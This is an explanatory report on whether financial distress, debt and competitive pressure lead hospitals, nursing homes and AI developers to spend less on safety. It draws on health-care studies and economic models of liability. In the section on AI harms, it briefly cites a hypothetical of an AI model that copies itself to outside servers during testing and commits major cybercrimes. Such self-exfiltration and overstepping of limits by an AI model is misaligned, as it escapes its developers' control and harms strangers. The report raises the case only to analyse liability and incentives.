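# Does financial pressure predict safety corner-cutting in AI adoption and development?

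## What financial pressure and corner-cutting mean, and how they are measured

Preventing harm takes money, time and staff. Researchers in finance and health care have studied how that spending changes when an organisation runs short of cash, owes too much or fears a rival. Most of their evidence comes from American hospitals and nursing homes. Their findings are relevant to artificial intelligence because hospitals and other firms must decide how carefully to check the AI they use, and AI developers must decide how carefully to test it before release.

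Adopters and developers of AI raise separate questions. An adopter is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, whether it built the system or bought it, such as a hospital with software that flags patients at risk of sepsis. The question for adopters is whether those under pressure check their AI less, for instance by skipping local evaluation, which means testing the tool on their own data and population. A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, and the question is whether developers under pressure release models with less care. A yes to one question would not settle the other. An adopter that skips a check mainly saves staff hours, while a developer mainly saves weeks and so avoids delay cost, which is the revenue or market position it would lose while a product waits for safety work.

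Corner-cutting means devoting less money, time or staff to preventing harm than the organisation would if it were not under pressure. A nursing home with few nurses is not cutting corners in this sense if it would employ just as few in a good year, even if its care is bad. Researchers cannot observe the same organisation with and without pressure at the same time, so every study of corner-cutting has to estimate what the organisation would have done without it.

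### Three kinds of pressure

The simplest kind of financial pressure is a shortage of cash. At its worst, it becomes financial distress, which ranges from struggling to pay what is owed to bankruptcy. *Hospital Margins Rebounded in 2023* (Levinson, Godwin and Neuman, 2024) found that 49% of America's sole community hospitals lost money on their operations that year. These hospitals are the only source of short-term inpatient care in their regions, so local competition is very unlikely to have caused the losses.

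A business that earns enough to cover its running costs can still come under financial pressure if it can't pay what it has promised its owners and lenders. In *Healthcare Provider Bankruptcies*, Antill, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied American nursing homes that filed for bankruptcy between 2010 and early 2020. Only 6% closed, and the researchers infer that most were sound businesses with too much debt. In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys an organisation, usually with borrowed money that the organisation must repay, so a financially sound home can suddenly become heavily indebted.

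Competitive pressure is the expected loss from moving more slowly than a rival, and a rich firm can face as much of it as a poor one. When the AI developer Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, described an "IPO race" with its competitor OpenAI. Which company lists first can matter even if neither is near insolvency. The example does not isolate competitive pressure, since companies list partly to raise cash, and new shareholders bring demands of their own. Still, competitive pressure differs from a shortage of cash, because a grant would help a rural hospital that cannot pay its nurses but would not slow two rich companies racing each other.

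### Why hospitals and nursing homes

Most of the evidence comes from health care, partly because the law requires providers to keep records. American hospitals and nursing homes that take patients on Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, must file yearly cost reports. Since late 2016, nursing homes have also had to submit daily staffing records based on payroll. Antill and colleagues obtained records of 1.1 billion shifts and linked them to court files and patients' health records.

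Buyers also find quality hard to judge. Gandhi and Olenski (2024), in *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care*, point out that families can learn little about a nursing home before admission and that moving a frail resident out again is risky. Adelino, Lewellen and McCartney (2022), in *Hospital Financial Health and Clinical Choices*, start from the hypothesis that a firm short of money may lower quality when customers have trouble observing it. A nursing home in financial trouble cannot easily raise its prices, because government largely sets what it earns through Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes). Hospitals have more room to raise prices because they negotiate with commercial insurers.

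Nursing homes are only partly comparable to AI developers. Buyers of AI also have trouble judging quality, but developers set their own prices, and there is no record like the nursing homes' payroll record for the hours people spend testing a model.

### Measuring money

Operating margin is operating income as a percentage of operating revenue. A hospital that takes in $100 million and spends $97 million has a margin of 3%. Total margin adds investment income and one-off gains such as the sale of a building. According to KFF's *Understanding Various Measures to Assess Hospital Finances* (2025), a guide from an American health-policy research group, total margin gives a fuller picture of a hospital's finances but obscures how the core business is doing.

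Published hospital margins differ between studies more than one would expect. For 2023, Levinson and colleagues calculated a margin of 5.2% for all American hospitals combined and an average of 2.9% when they weighted every hospital equally. The combined figure is higher because hospitals with more revenue tend to have higher margins. Langabeer, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Severe Financial Distress in U.S. Acute Care Hospitals*, calculated a mean of −6.54% for the same year. Both studies used Medicare cost reports, but the second had a smaller sample, and they probably differed in how they defined operating income and treated extreme values. Margins are therefore almost useless for comparing hospitals across studies, though they can be used to rank hospitals within one study.

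A negative margin also doesn't prove that a hospital is short of cash. A closer measure is days cash on hand, the number of days a hospital could keep paying its expenses from reserves it is free to spend. An earlier KFF analysis, cited by Levinson and colleagues, found that most nonprofit hospitals and health systems with negative margins still had at least "strong" reserves in 2022, although its data under-represented the financially weakest ones. Some of those loss-making sole community hospitals may therefore have had ample reserves.

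Leverage is how much an organisation relies on debt rather than its owners' money for financing. Langabeer and colleagues measure it as total liabilities divided by total equity. A nursing home with $8 million of debt and $2 million of equity has a ratio of 4, and it owes interest on that debt even in bad years.

The Altman Z-score rolls several such ratios into one index of distress. Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published it in 1968. He took 66 manufacturers, half of them bankrupt, and searched 22 financial ratios for the combination that best told the two groups apart. Hospital researchers use a later version for firms outside manufacturing, which Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, gives as:

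Z″ = 6.56X₁ + 3.26X₂ + 6.72X₃ + 1.05X₄

X₁ is working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts), X₂ is retained earnings (the profits the firm has kept over its whole life) and X₃ is earnings before interest and tax, each divided by total assets. X₄ is equity divided by total liabilities. A low score indicates weak finances. Enumah, Resnick and Chang (2022), in *Association of measured quality with financial health among U.S. hospitals*, report 2018 medians of 0.22, 0.67, 0.11 and 0.93 for the four ratios. A hospital with those ratios would score 1.44 + 2.18 + 0.74 + 0.98 = 5.34. If X₁ and X₃ were zero, X₂ were 0.2 and X₄ were 0.5, the score would be about 1.2.

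Enumah and colleagues and Langabeer and colleagues both classify hospitals as distressed if they score below about 1.8. By that standard, 22.0% of the hospitals in Langabeer and colleagues' sample were in severe distress in 2023. Altman recommended a cut-off of 1.81 for his original manufacturing formula, but he changed the cut-offs when he re-estimated the weights for other industries. *Risk of Closure Among Independent and Multihospital-Affiliated Rural Hospitals* uses the same non-manufacturing version as the other two papers but sets the cut-off at 2.8. A hospital scoring 2.5 would therefore count as distressed in that paper but not in the other two.

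A low score also does not mean that a firm will go bankrupt. Altman reports that the share of all firms scoring below 1.81 on his original formula rose to 15 to 20%, and he counts this as a rise in false alarms. The formula also gives young firms lower scores because they have had no time to build up retained earnings. Altman defends this by arguing that young firms fail more often. But a young AI developer with rich backers would score badly for a reason that has little to do with whether it can pay its bills.

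Owners can also make a firm look poorer than it is. Gandhi and Olenski studied Illinois nursing homes that pay inflated rents and management fees to companies with the same owners. They estimate that these payments removed 68% of the industry's 2019 profits from the homes' accounts. Anyone who relies on these accounts may attribute corner-cutting to a shortage of cash when it was the owners' choice.

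### Measuring safety

Staffing hours are the measure closest to the spending decision. The nursing homes in Antill and colleagues' data averaged 2,052 nursing hours a week per 100 beds, a little under three hours per bed per day. Hours don't show how well nurses know the residents, so the researchers also counted how many workers had done fewer than 60 shifts at the home.

Process measures record whether staff did the right thing in time. For example, *Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) measures how often doctors open a heart-attack patient's blocked artery within 90 minutes of arrival. Nursing home inspections provide similar information. State inspectors make unannounced visits at most 15 months apart and check compliance with about 200 standards.

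An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness, such as an infection, a fall or a bedsore. Medicare combines several kinds of adverse events in hospitals into one score, PSI-90, where a higher score is worse.

Readmission and mortality rates measure the share of patients who come back unplanned, or die, within 30 days. Raw rates would make hospitals that take sicker patients look worse, so Medicare adjusts them for risk. For readmissions, as Enumah and colleagues explain, it multiplies the national rate by the ratio of the readmissions predicted from the hospital's own record to those expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. If the prediction is 18 per 100 patients, the expectation 16 and the national rate 15, the published rate is 15 × 18/16, or 16.9. The adjustment can only use what the records contain, so it will miss, for example,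 that a patient has nobody at home to help. The published readmission rate is also a three-year average, so one terrible year raises it by only about a third as much as it would raise a single-year rate.

### Why poor hospitals with bad results prove little

If hospitals with low margins also had more readmissions, saving money on care would be only one of several explanations that fit equally well. Another is that their patients are poorer. Levinson and colleagues report that in 2023 the quarter of hospitals with the highest share of Medicaid patients had an operating margin of 2.3%, against 7.0% for the quarter with the lowest share. Poorer patients bring in less revenue, and they may also arrive in worse health and go home to worse conditions. A third explanation is bad management, which may harm both a hospital's finances and its care.

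Causation may also run the other way, with poor care weakening a hospital's finances. Enumah and colleagues analysed their data this way, treating quality as the driver and finances as the outcome. Hospitals in the best fifth for readmissions had operating margins 0.95 points higher than those in the worst fifth, and the gap was about as large when the researchers compared one year's quality with the next year's margin. This direction is plausible because Medicare cuts its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions, and complications cost money to treat. The study cannot prove either direction, but it shows that a correlation alone is weak evidence that financial pressure harms care.

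### Isolating the effect of money

A credit shock, a sudden tightening of borrowing that the borrower did not cause, avoids much of this problem. Aghamolla and colleagues studied one caused by bank stress tests, which the Federal Reserve has run since 2012 to see whether large banks would survive a crisis. After a test, banks tend to reduce or reprice their riskier loans, and hospitals are risky borrowers. The Federal Reserve chose the banks by size, without considering the hospitals they lent to, so neither poor patients nor bad managers easily explain why one hospital's credit tightened and another's did not. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress?*, compare how deaths change at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals after shocks to their ability to borrow. This comparison helps separate the effects of a cash shortage from those of owners' demands.

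To turn such a shock into an estimate, researchers use difference-in-differences: they compare the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. With invented numbers:

| Readmissions per 100 patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals whose bank faced a test | 15.0 | 16.2 | +1.2 |
| Hospitals whose bank did not | 14.0 | 14.5 | +0.5 |

The estimated effect is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 1.7, but 1.0 of that gap existed before any bank faced a test. Following only the affected hospitals would give 1.2, which includes whatever raised readmissions everywhere, perhaps a bad flu season.

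This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock. A local slump that both bankrupted a nursing home and drove away its nurses would violate this assumption. Antill and colleagues matched each bankrupt home with up to five others of similar size, occupancy and share of Medicare patients, and followed staffing week by week. They reasoned that a slow slump would not produce a sharp change just after a filing. This argument is a little weaker because the shift towards newer staff took more than three months to show up clearly. Their estimate also covers only the move from distress into bankruptcy, so it leaves out any harm the debts had done before the filing.

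Patients raise a separate difficulty, because they choose where to go. If healthier people avoid a bankrupt home, its results get worse with no change in care. Antill and colleagues deal with this through an instrument, a variable that shifts where patients end up but should have no other bearing on their health. Theirs is distance. For each ZIP code they estimate, from distances alone, the probability p that a patient picks each nursing home within 50 miles, and then add up the probabilities for the homes that filed for bankruptcy in the previous three years:

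w = Σ p × B, where B is 1 for a recently bankrupt home and 0 for any other.

If a home files for bankruptcy, w might rise from 0 to 0.5 in the ZIP code next door but only to 0.1 across town. If hospital admissions then rise by 0.4 percentage points more next door than across town, the implied effect of being in a bankrupt home is 0.4 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1), or one percentage point. Because w does not depend on which home each patient actually chooses, healthier patients who avoid the bankrupt home cannot distort it. The method still fails if living near a newly bankrupt home harms people in some other way, and the researchers concede that no test can rule that out.

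### Prediction and causation

Financial distress predicts harm if harm is more common at distressed organisations, whatever the reason. It causes harm if the same organisation would have done less harm with more money or less debt. A regulator needs only prediction to decide which organisations to inspect first. If low-margin hospitals hurt more patients, it makes sense to inspect them earlier, even when the cause is bad management. A ranking of hospitals by risk is enough for this. The Sheps Center, a health-research centre at the University of North Carolina, renamed the categories of its Financial Distress Index because the index shows which rural hospitals are at higher risk than others, not how high the risk is.

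The policies that Antill and colleagues put to regulators include closer monitoring of bankruptcies, subsidies for distressed nursing homes and limits on debt. Monitoring can be justified even if financial distress only predicts poor care, but subsidies and debt limits protect residents only if a lack of money or too much debt causes it. If the cause is incompetent managers, a subsidy pays for more of the same care. Prediction may also stop working once owners know that regulators rely on it. Nursing-home owners currently gain from looking poor, because low reported profits help them argue for higher payment rates. If low reported profits also led to inspections, some owners would presumably start to report higher profits.

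## Why a shortage of money can make a firm spend less on safety

Economists have described several ways that a shortage of money or heavy debt can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent harm. Most of them can be understood by comparing what a precaution costs the firm with what it saves.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 6%. The accident would do $100 million of harm, so the precaution prevents $4 million of harm on average. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does will buy it. If c is the cost, Δp the fall in the probability of an accident and H the harm, the firm buys when

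c < Δp × H

A firm in financial trouble faces a different sum:

c(1 + λ) < s × Δp × (min(H, A) + R)

Here A is the firm's assets, and min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. R is what the firm would lose through damage to its reputation, s is the chance that it survives long enough to pay for the harm, and λ is the extra cost of spending a dollar when cash is scarce. For a firm with A = $100 million, s = 1, and R and λ both zero, the calculation is the same as before, and the firm buys because 2 is less than 4. The inequality roughly summarizes several models whose assumptions don't all agree.

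### Harm larger than the firm's assets

A firm can't pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment proof". Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. Similarly, a firm with A = $30 million saves only 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million, by taking the precaution, so it doesn't buy it, even though the precaution would prevent $4 million of harm. The firm would need more than $50 million of assets for the purchase to make sense. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proves more generally that firms with very few assets take no care, and that above that point care rises with assets.

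Low assets can also lead a firm into activities it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. Most of that damage would fall on other people, so the plant can look profitable to the company even if its risks outweigh its benefits.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the law requires. The $1.2 million figure applies under strict liability, where the firm pays for any accident it causes. If the law requires this precaution, a firm that buys it owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that skips it has a 10% chance of losing $30 million. Spending $2 million therefore avoids an expected loss of $3 million. The precaution becomes worth buying for a firm with $20 million in assets, instead of $50 million.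 But the negligence rule only helps if a court can find out whether the firm took the precaution.

Shavell also assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If care costs money, the firm has less left to lose in an accident, which slightly reduces the real cost of care. In the example, the firm spends $2 million on care but would have lost that money to victims anyway in 6% of cases, so the real cost is $1.88 million, still more than $1.2 million. The reduction is large only when accidents are likely, so it makes little difference for rare disasters. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, for a firm with considerable assets, the judgment-proof problem matters only for large catastrophes. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines the two remedies in its title.

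### Harm that comes due after the firm has failed

If the firm again has $100 million of assets, but only a 40% chance of surviving until the victims' claims arrive, the precaution is worth 0.4 × $4 million, or $1.6 million, to the firm, so it does not buy the precaution. This is because if the firm fails first for some other reason, its owners have already lost their money and a later claim takes nothing more from them.

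In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout describes, the threat of failure can also make a firm more careful, because the owners of a failed firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of failure, the owners have more to protect. A firm with $30 million of assets and future profits worth $40 million stands to lose $70 million, so the precaution saves it $2.8 million and the firm buys it. Such a firm may even take more care than is efficient. If poor profits are the most likely cause, spending on safety makes failure more likely, and the firm takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict. A firm short of cash is more likely to be in this second position.

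In the model, a firm's possible profits cluster around one typical value. Evans and Gilpatric accept that this may not suit a firm launching a major new product that will either succeed or fail. For such a firm, having more assets can increase care at some asset levels and reduce it at others. Many young AI companies probably fit this description, so the simple version of the model may not apply to them.

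### When lenders take the gain

Debt can stop owners from paying for a precaution even when the precaution would make the business more valuable. Economists call this debt overhang, and the argument comes from *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976).

Take a nursing home that owes $10 million and will be worth $8 million when the debt falls due. Spending $2 million on maintenance and training now would raise that to $11 million, a gain of $3 million. But the lenders have first claim on $10 million, so the owners would put in $2 million and get back $1 million. They refuse. They would agree only if the spending added more than $4 million, or twice its cost, which amounts to λ = 1. At that level even the firm with $100 million of assets only breaks even on its precaution, since both sides of the inequality equal $4 million. (λ is shorthand here. The lenders take the first $2 million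 of any gain, so a larger project would face a smaller λ.)

Myers assumes that managers act for the shareholders and that the debt falls due after they have to decide. He counts maintenance, recruitment and training as spending that owners may withhold. He also assumes perfect capital markets, so nobody in his model is short of cash, and the owners could raise the $2 million if they wanted to. By contrast, a hospital that has run out of money and cannot borrow has to take the $2 million from wages or medicines. A grant would help that hospital. It might do nothing for the indebted nursing home, because the owners would rather pay the money out to themselves, but reducing the home's debt would help.

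Lenders can gain by reducing the debt. If they cut it to $8.5 million, the owners would get $2.5 million for the $2 million they put in, and the lenders would get $8.5 million instead of $8 million. Myers thinks such deals are possible but costly. The two sides tend to distrust each other by the time they negotiate, and the lenders can't rely on the managers' estimate of what the spending would achieve.

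### Gambling with other people's money

Owners with little of their own money at stake may also prefer riskier projects. Jensen and Meckling (1976) observe that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000, because the owner would be drawn to projects with a small chance of a large payoff. He would keep most of the gains, and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

Suppose a firm owes $50 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one pays $60 million. The risky one is equally likely to pay $100 million or $10 million, which averages $55 million. After repaying the debt, the safe project leaves the owners $10 million. The risky one leaves them $50 million or nothing, $25 million on average, so the owners choose it even though it is worth less overall. The lenders' expected repayment drops from $50 million to $30 million.

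Skipping a precaution is a similar gamble: it saves a small, certain amount of money but carries a small chance of ruin. The owners care about how much they themselves can lose, which is the firm's assets minus its debt. If a firm has $100 million of assets and $70 million of debt, its owners can lose only $30 million, so they will turn down the precaution just as the $30 million firm did.

The argument applies only if owners can switch to the riskier project after they have borrowed. Jensen and Meckling add that lenders who expect this will demand better terms at the start, so the owners bear the cost of their own incentive to switch. Patients and bystanders sign no loan agreement, so they cannot charge for the risk in this way.

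### Forces in the other direction

Besides charging more, lenders can restrict what a borrower does. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on dividends or new debt, and a lender may gain control when the borrower breaks one. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 oil and gas companies, which can either explore for new fields or drill in known ones. Exploratory wells failed about six times as often as wells in known fields. The share of investment that companies put into exploration was 21.6% lower when their leverage was in the top quarter, the opposite of what we would expect if firms near failure gambled. Gilje also found that after debts suddenly became heavier in 1998 and 2008, companies with stricter covenants cut back on risk the most.

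*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) found that after hurricanes, moderately distressed industrial firms moved into riskier lines of business with poor prospects, while highly distressed firms, whose lenders had gained control, did not. Such gambling may therefore do the most damage before lenders step in. Neither study measured safety, though. A lender protects its loan by discouraging a speculative oil well, but it has much less reason to protect a safety check that mainly benefits strangers, and might prefer that the firm save the money.

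Managers under threat may also become rigid instead of reckless. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) gathered evidence that threatened people and organisations take in less information and concentrate control. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research since then and describes the core claim as a return to familiar responses, even unsuitable ones. It finds that researchers still haven't established which threats produce this effect. Rigidity could help or harm safety. A hospital might keep a hand-washing check it has run for years but never start testing its new AI software.

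Reputation, the R in the inequality, can make up for a lack of assets. If an accident would also cost the $30 million firm $25 million in lost business, the precaution saves it 4% of $55 million, or $2.2 million, so the firm buys the precaution. But a firm benefits from its reputation only if it survives, and with s = 0.4 the saving falls to $0.88 million. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, show that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less believable, though it may make the promise more believable if the firm's assets would sell for a lot in liquidation. Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that the quality of airlines' service fell in financial distress, which is consistent with debt making the promise less believable.

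A nonprofit hospital may care about the full harm to patients, including harm it could never pay for. In the inequality, H then replaces min(H, A), and a nonprofit with $30 million of assets buys the precaution. But caring about patients does not lower λ. A nonprofit with no cash and no credit still has to find the $2 million, so its goals should protect patients better when the problem is limited liability than when it is a shortage of cash.

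Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that plenty of money can cause trouble too, because managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on bad ones. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, American oil companies kept exploring even though, by the estimates he cites, each dollar spent brought in less than 60 to 90 cents. They also bought retailers and office-equipment makers, mostly with poor results. Debt would have forced them to pay out the cash instead. By this argument, a shortage of money may prevent some dangerous ventures from starting, but it gives no reason to expect more care in those that go ahead. Jensen adds that debt is less important for controlling fast-growing firms with no spare cash, because they must keep raising money from investors, who can judge their plans each time. AI developers that depend on new funding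 are in that position, but investors mainly judge whether a plan will make money.

### Which precautions should go first

The accounts differ on which precautions a struggling firm would drop. The table shows the most that two hypothetical firms would pay to lower the chance of an accident by four percentage points. The healthy firm has $300 million of assets and is sure to survive. The distressed firm has $50 million and a 40% chance of lasting five years. R and λ are zero for both.

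| Harm to others | Healthy firm | Distressed firm |
|---|---|---|
| $50m, due at once | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| $50m, due in five years | $2.0m | $0.8m |
| $200m, due at once | $8.0m | $2.0m |
| $200m, due in five years | $8.0m | $0.8m |
| $50m, due at once, but victims trace it to the firm only half the time | $1.0m | $1.0m |

If low assets are the cause, firms should neglect only harms too large for them to pay for. If doubt about survival is the cause, they should neglect delayed harms of any size. If scarce cash is the cause, they should spend less on preventing harms of every kind, and less on things unrelated to safety. With λ = 0.25, every figure in the right-hand column falls by a fifth, including the one for a modest harm that the firm must pay for at once. So if a hospital short of cash cuts back on preventing infections that show up within days, scarce cash is a better explanation than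 limited liability. Gambling should fade once lenders take control, and debt overhang should fade once they write down the debt.

The distressed firm in the last row would pay no less than the healthy one to prevent a hidden harm, because both neglect harms that victims often can't trace. Poor protection against hidden harm is therefore not in itself evidence of financial pressure. But a cash shortage can more easily make a firm drop these precautions, because the amount it would pay for them exceeds their cost by less. If a precaution costs $0.9 million, the distressed firm at λ = 0.25 drops it when the harm is half-hidden, because it would pay only $0.8 million to prevent that harm. It would keep the precaution if victims could always trace the harm, because it would then pay up to $1.6 million.

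### How AI harms compare

Some AI harms are both hidden and too large for the company to pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes young companies that sell automated legal advice. These companies can serve thousands of users with little money, so one systematic error could do far more damage than they could pay for. Many also disclaim liability in their terms of service. Users who want compensation must show what went wrong inside an opaque system, which requires the kind of legal help they couldn't afford in the first place. The failures are also harder to notice because many other customers get good advice. Some of these harms aren't delayed, though, since a person whose case collapses may find out within months, even if they don't learn that the software was to blame.

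If a hospital's AI software misses a patient with sepsis, the harm is terrible for the patient but usually small relative to the hospital's assets. The harm can appear within hours, but it may be hard to trace to the software because the patient was already ill and staff might have missed the signs too. For adopters like this, hidden harm and scarce cash are probably more important than the judgment-proof problem.

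The judgment-proof argument is weak for ordinary harms caused by large developers, because they have assets to lose, but it becomes relevant again for catastrophes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims would be strangers who can't take their business elsewhere, so the developer's reputation with its customers gives them less protection. Trout also notes that governments cannot credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry, which further weakens the incentive to take care. For smaller harms, a rich developer with good prospects has little reason to worry about A, s or λ. It may still skip a precaution because c, which includes the cost of being delayed and falling behind a rival, is high.

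## Hospitals that lose income or credit

If hospitals cut corners when money is short, their patients should come to more harm. The simplest test is to compare hospitals with different profit margins, but researchers who have done this disagree about whether patients come to more harm where margins are lower.

Encinosa and Bernard (2005), in *Hospital finances and patient safety outcomes*, sorted 176 Florida hospitals into four tiers by profit margin and compared more than a million surgical stays. Adverse events were most common in the tier with the lowest margins. A companion study in *Advances in Patient Safety* (2005), a collection of US government-funded research, covered 373,814 stays at 188 Florida hospitals, all for Medicare patients over 64 who had major surgery between 1996 and 1999. The researchers adjusted for each patient's age, sex, race and 30 chronic conditions, and used each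 hospital's margin from the year before because financial trouble takes time to affect care. The table compares hospitals that lost money with hospitals whose margins were above 10%.

| Outcome | Average rate | Increase in odds at loss-making hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Complication of the surgery itself | 2.5% | 13.7% |
| Complication linked to nursing, such as a bedsore | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 24.1% |
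| Death after a potentially preventable complication | 11.3% | 26% |

With an average death rate of 2.6%, a 24% increase means about six more deaths per 1,000 operations. Surgical complications were significantly more common only at hospitals that lost money. Patients at hospitals with margins between 0 and 5% did about as well as those at the most profitable ones. Nursing complications and deaths became more common as margins fell.

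Bazzoli and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 11 states and reported no significant relationship between a hospital's finances and its quality of care (*Hospital financial condition and the quality of patient care*, 2008). But *Hospital financial condition and operational decisions* (2007), also by Bazzoli and colleagues, reports that hospitals under growing financial pressure between 1995 and 2000 invested less in buildings and equipment and complied less well with accreditation standards. The two results can both be right, because this is corner-cutting even if no patient is hurt. The researchers suggest that such neglect may contribute to bad outcomes.

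Two later studies found a link between hospitals' finances and their quality of care. *Correlation between hospital finances and quality and safety of patient care* (Akinleye, McNutt and colleagues, 2019) combined 17 financial measures into one score and 46 measures of quality and safety into another, for 108 hospitals in New York State. The correlation between the scores was 0.34 after adjustment for factors such as hospital size and the share of patients on Medicaid. Enumah and colleagues found in their national data that hospitals in the best fifth for readmissions had 44% lower odds of financial distress than those in the worst fifth.

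### Why the studies disagree

A hospital's margin is a poor measure of what it can afford. Akinleye and colleagues found that operating margin and total margin were each poor predictors of quality and safety on their own. Their combined financial score did better, probably because it also included cash, debts and the state of the buildings.

Spending on safety also directly lowers a hospital's margin. Enumah and colleagues cite an estimate that hospitals spend 1 to 2% of their operating revenue on improving quality. A hospital that spends 1.5% could raise its margin by 1.5 percentage points by cutting all of that spending, which is more than the 0.95-point gap in margin between the best and worst fifths of hospitals for readmissions. A low margin can therefore mean that a hospital can't afford to protect its patients or that it already spends heavily on doing so. These two effects partly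 cancel out in a simple comparison of margins and safety.

The studies also measured quality in different ways. In New York, patients' ratings of their care did the most to distinguish good hospitals from bad ones, and at some hospitals only 10% of patients had answered the survey. The Florida researchers counted complications and deaths. *Performing well in financial management and quality of care* (Dong, 2015) checked whether heart patients got the recommended treatment, and found a significant relationship with hospitals' finances between 2005 and 2010. Bazzoli and colleagues warn that hospitals in poor financial condition are likely to opt out of voluntary quality reporting because collecting the data costs money, so data can be missing for the hospitals most relevant to this question.

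None of these comparisons rules out bad management as an explanation. The Florida researchers compared hospitals within the same local area, which removes some differences between rich and poor districts, but they did not compare each hospital with itself over time.

### What happened when loans became dearer

The bank stress tests described earlier give much better evidence about cause. Aghamolla and colleagues followed 3,658 private and non-profit hospitals from 2010 to 2016. Of these, 505 had loans from one of 26 banks that had their first stress test in those years.

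The estimates below come from a December 2022 draft by Aghamolla and colleagues. The abstract of the article they published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024 reports the same pattern, including the rise in readmissions and deaths, but doesn't give the size of the effects. The tables in the published article's appendix, *Online Appendix for "Merchants of Death"*, use fewer control variables than the draft. The final estimates may therefore differ, but probably only slightly, because the draft also reports results with fewer controls and they were very similar.

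**Loans.** After the tests, lenders charged affected hospitals 0.63 to 0.75 percentage points more, on top of an average mark-up of 3.88% over the benchmark rate. New loans were also 36% smaller. The tested banks raised their rates for other companies too, but by much less. The average borrower in the sample owed banks $144.3 million, so an extra 0.75 points would cost it about $1.08 million a year, or 13.5% of the average hospital's annual profit.

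The hospitals earned the money back by treating more people. Revenue from patients rose by 5.7%. Hospitals treated 2.35 more patients per bed each year, or about 367 more per hospital, while the number of beds did not rise significantly. The additional patients came mainly through the emergency department, where doctors have some discretion over whom to admit, and from planned operations such as hip replacements. Admissions rose more for milder conditions than for severe ones, and rose most among privately insured patients, whose insurers usually pay the most. Admissions for heart attacks and childbirth, which hospitals can't easily increase, did not change significantly.

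The American hospital chain Health Management Associates illustrates how managers can bring about such an increase. According to the US Department of Justice, the chain set targets for the share of emergency patients its doctors should admit, including 50% of those aged 65 and over, and threatened to fire doctors who did not raise their numbers. The chain was not one of the affected borrowers, and its conduct predates the stress tests, so its case is not evidence about the 505 hospitals.

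Insurers usually pay an American hospital a fixed amount per admission, based on the diagnosis, so the hospital keeps more of the payment when it does fewer tests or shortens the stay. Affected hospitals carried out 1.8% fewer procedures per patient and sent privately insured patients home slightly sooner.

In 15 states, the researchers could link patients to the doctors who treated them. The number of doctors treating each type of patient stayed the same while the number of patients rose, so each doctor had more patients. These records identify doctors but not nurses, so they do not show whether nurses' workloads also rose.

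**Treatment.** Staff missed more standard steps in care. On five of six measures, the share of patients who did not get the right treatment in time rose by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, from averages between 3.2% and 6.5%. The change was 1.4 points for heart-attack patients who needed doctors to open a blocked artery within 90 minutes. Patients also rated affected hospitals lower on all eight questions the researchers examined, including how well doctors and nurses communicated.

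After the credit shock, readmission rates rose by about 0.3 percentage points for each of pneumonia, heart failure and heart attack. For comparison, the federal programme that penalises hospitals for readmissions had reduced the pneumonia rate by 0.4 points. The researchers estimate that the shock led to 1,495 additional readmissions and 859 additional deaths from pneumonia a year across the affected hospitals, or about three readmissions and 1.7 deaths per hospital.

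These totals probably overstate the harm caused by worse care. The number of pneumonia patients readmitted rose by 10.1%, but the readmission rate rose by only 0.3 points, or about 2% of a typical rate of 15%. Medicare's averaging of rates over several years may explain some of this gap, but most of the additional readmissions probably came from treating more pneumonia patients. The 859 deaths likewise include some patients who would otherwise have died in another hospital or at home. The death rate for pneumonia also rose significantly, so worse care probably killed some people, but fewer than 859 a year.

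The results for heart attacks are easier to interpret, because affected hospitals did not admit significantly more heart-attack patients. Readmissions after a heart attack still rose by 2.6%, and deaths rose too, although many hospitals did not report them. The shift towards milder cases doesn't explain the worse outcomes either, because, as Aghamolla and colleagues point out, healthier patients should have lowered readmission rates.

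### Better accounts, worse care

These hospitals' finances improved while their care got worse. Profit margins rose by 1.2 percentage points and profits by $1.1 million to $1.4 million a year, enough to cover the additional interest. Their liabilities fell relative to their assets. A regulator or investor who looked only at the accounts would have concluded that the hospitals were doing well.

Aghamolla and colleagues argue that hospitals want both profit and healthy patients, and that more expensive credit led them to give more weight to profit. On this view, the hospitals had not already taken this money because they were giving up some profit to treat patients better, not because they were badly run. After the shock, they could no longer afford to give up as much.

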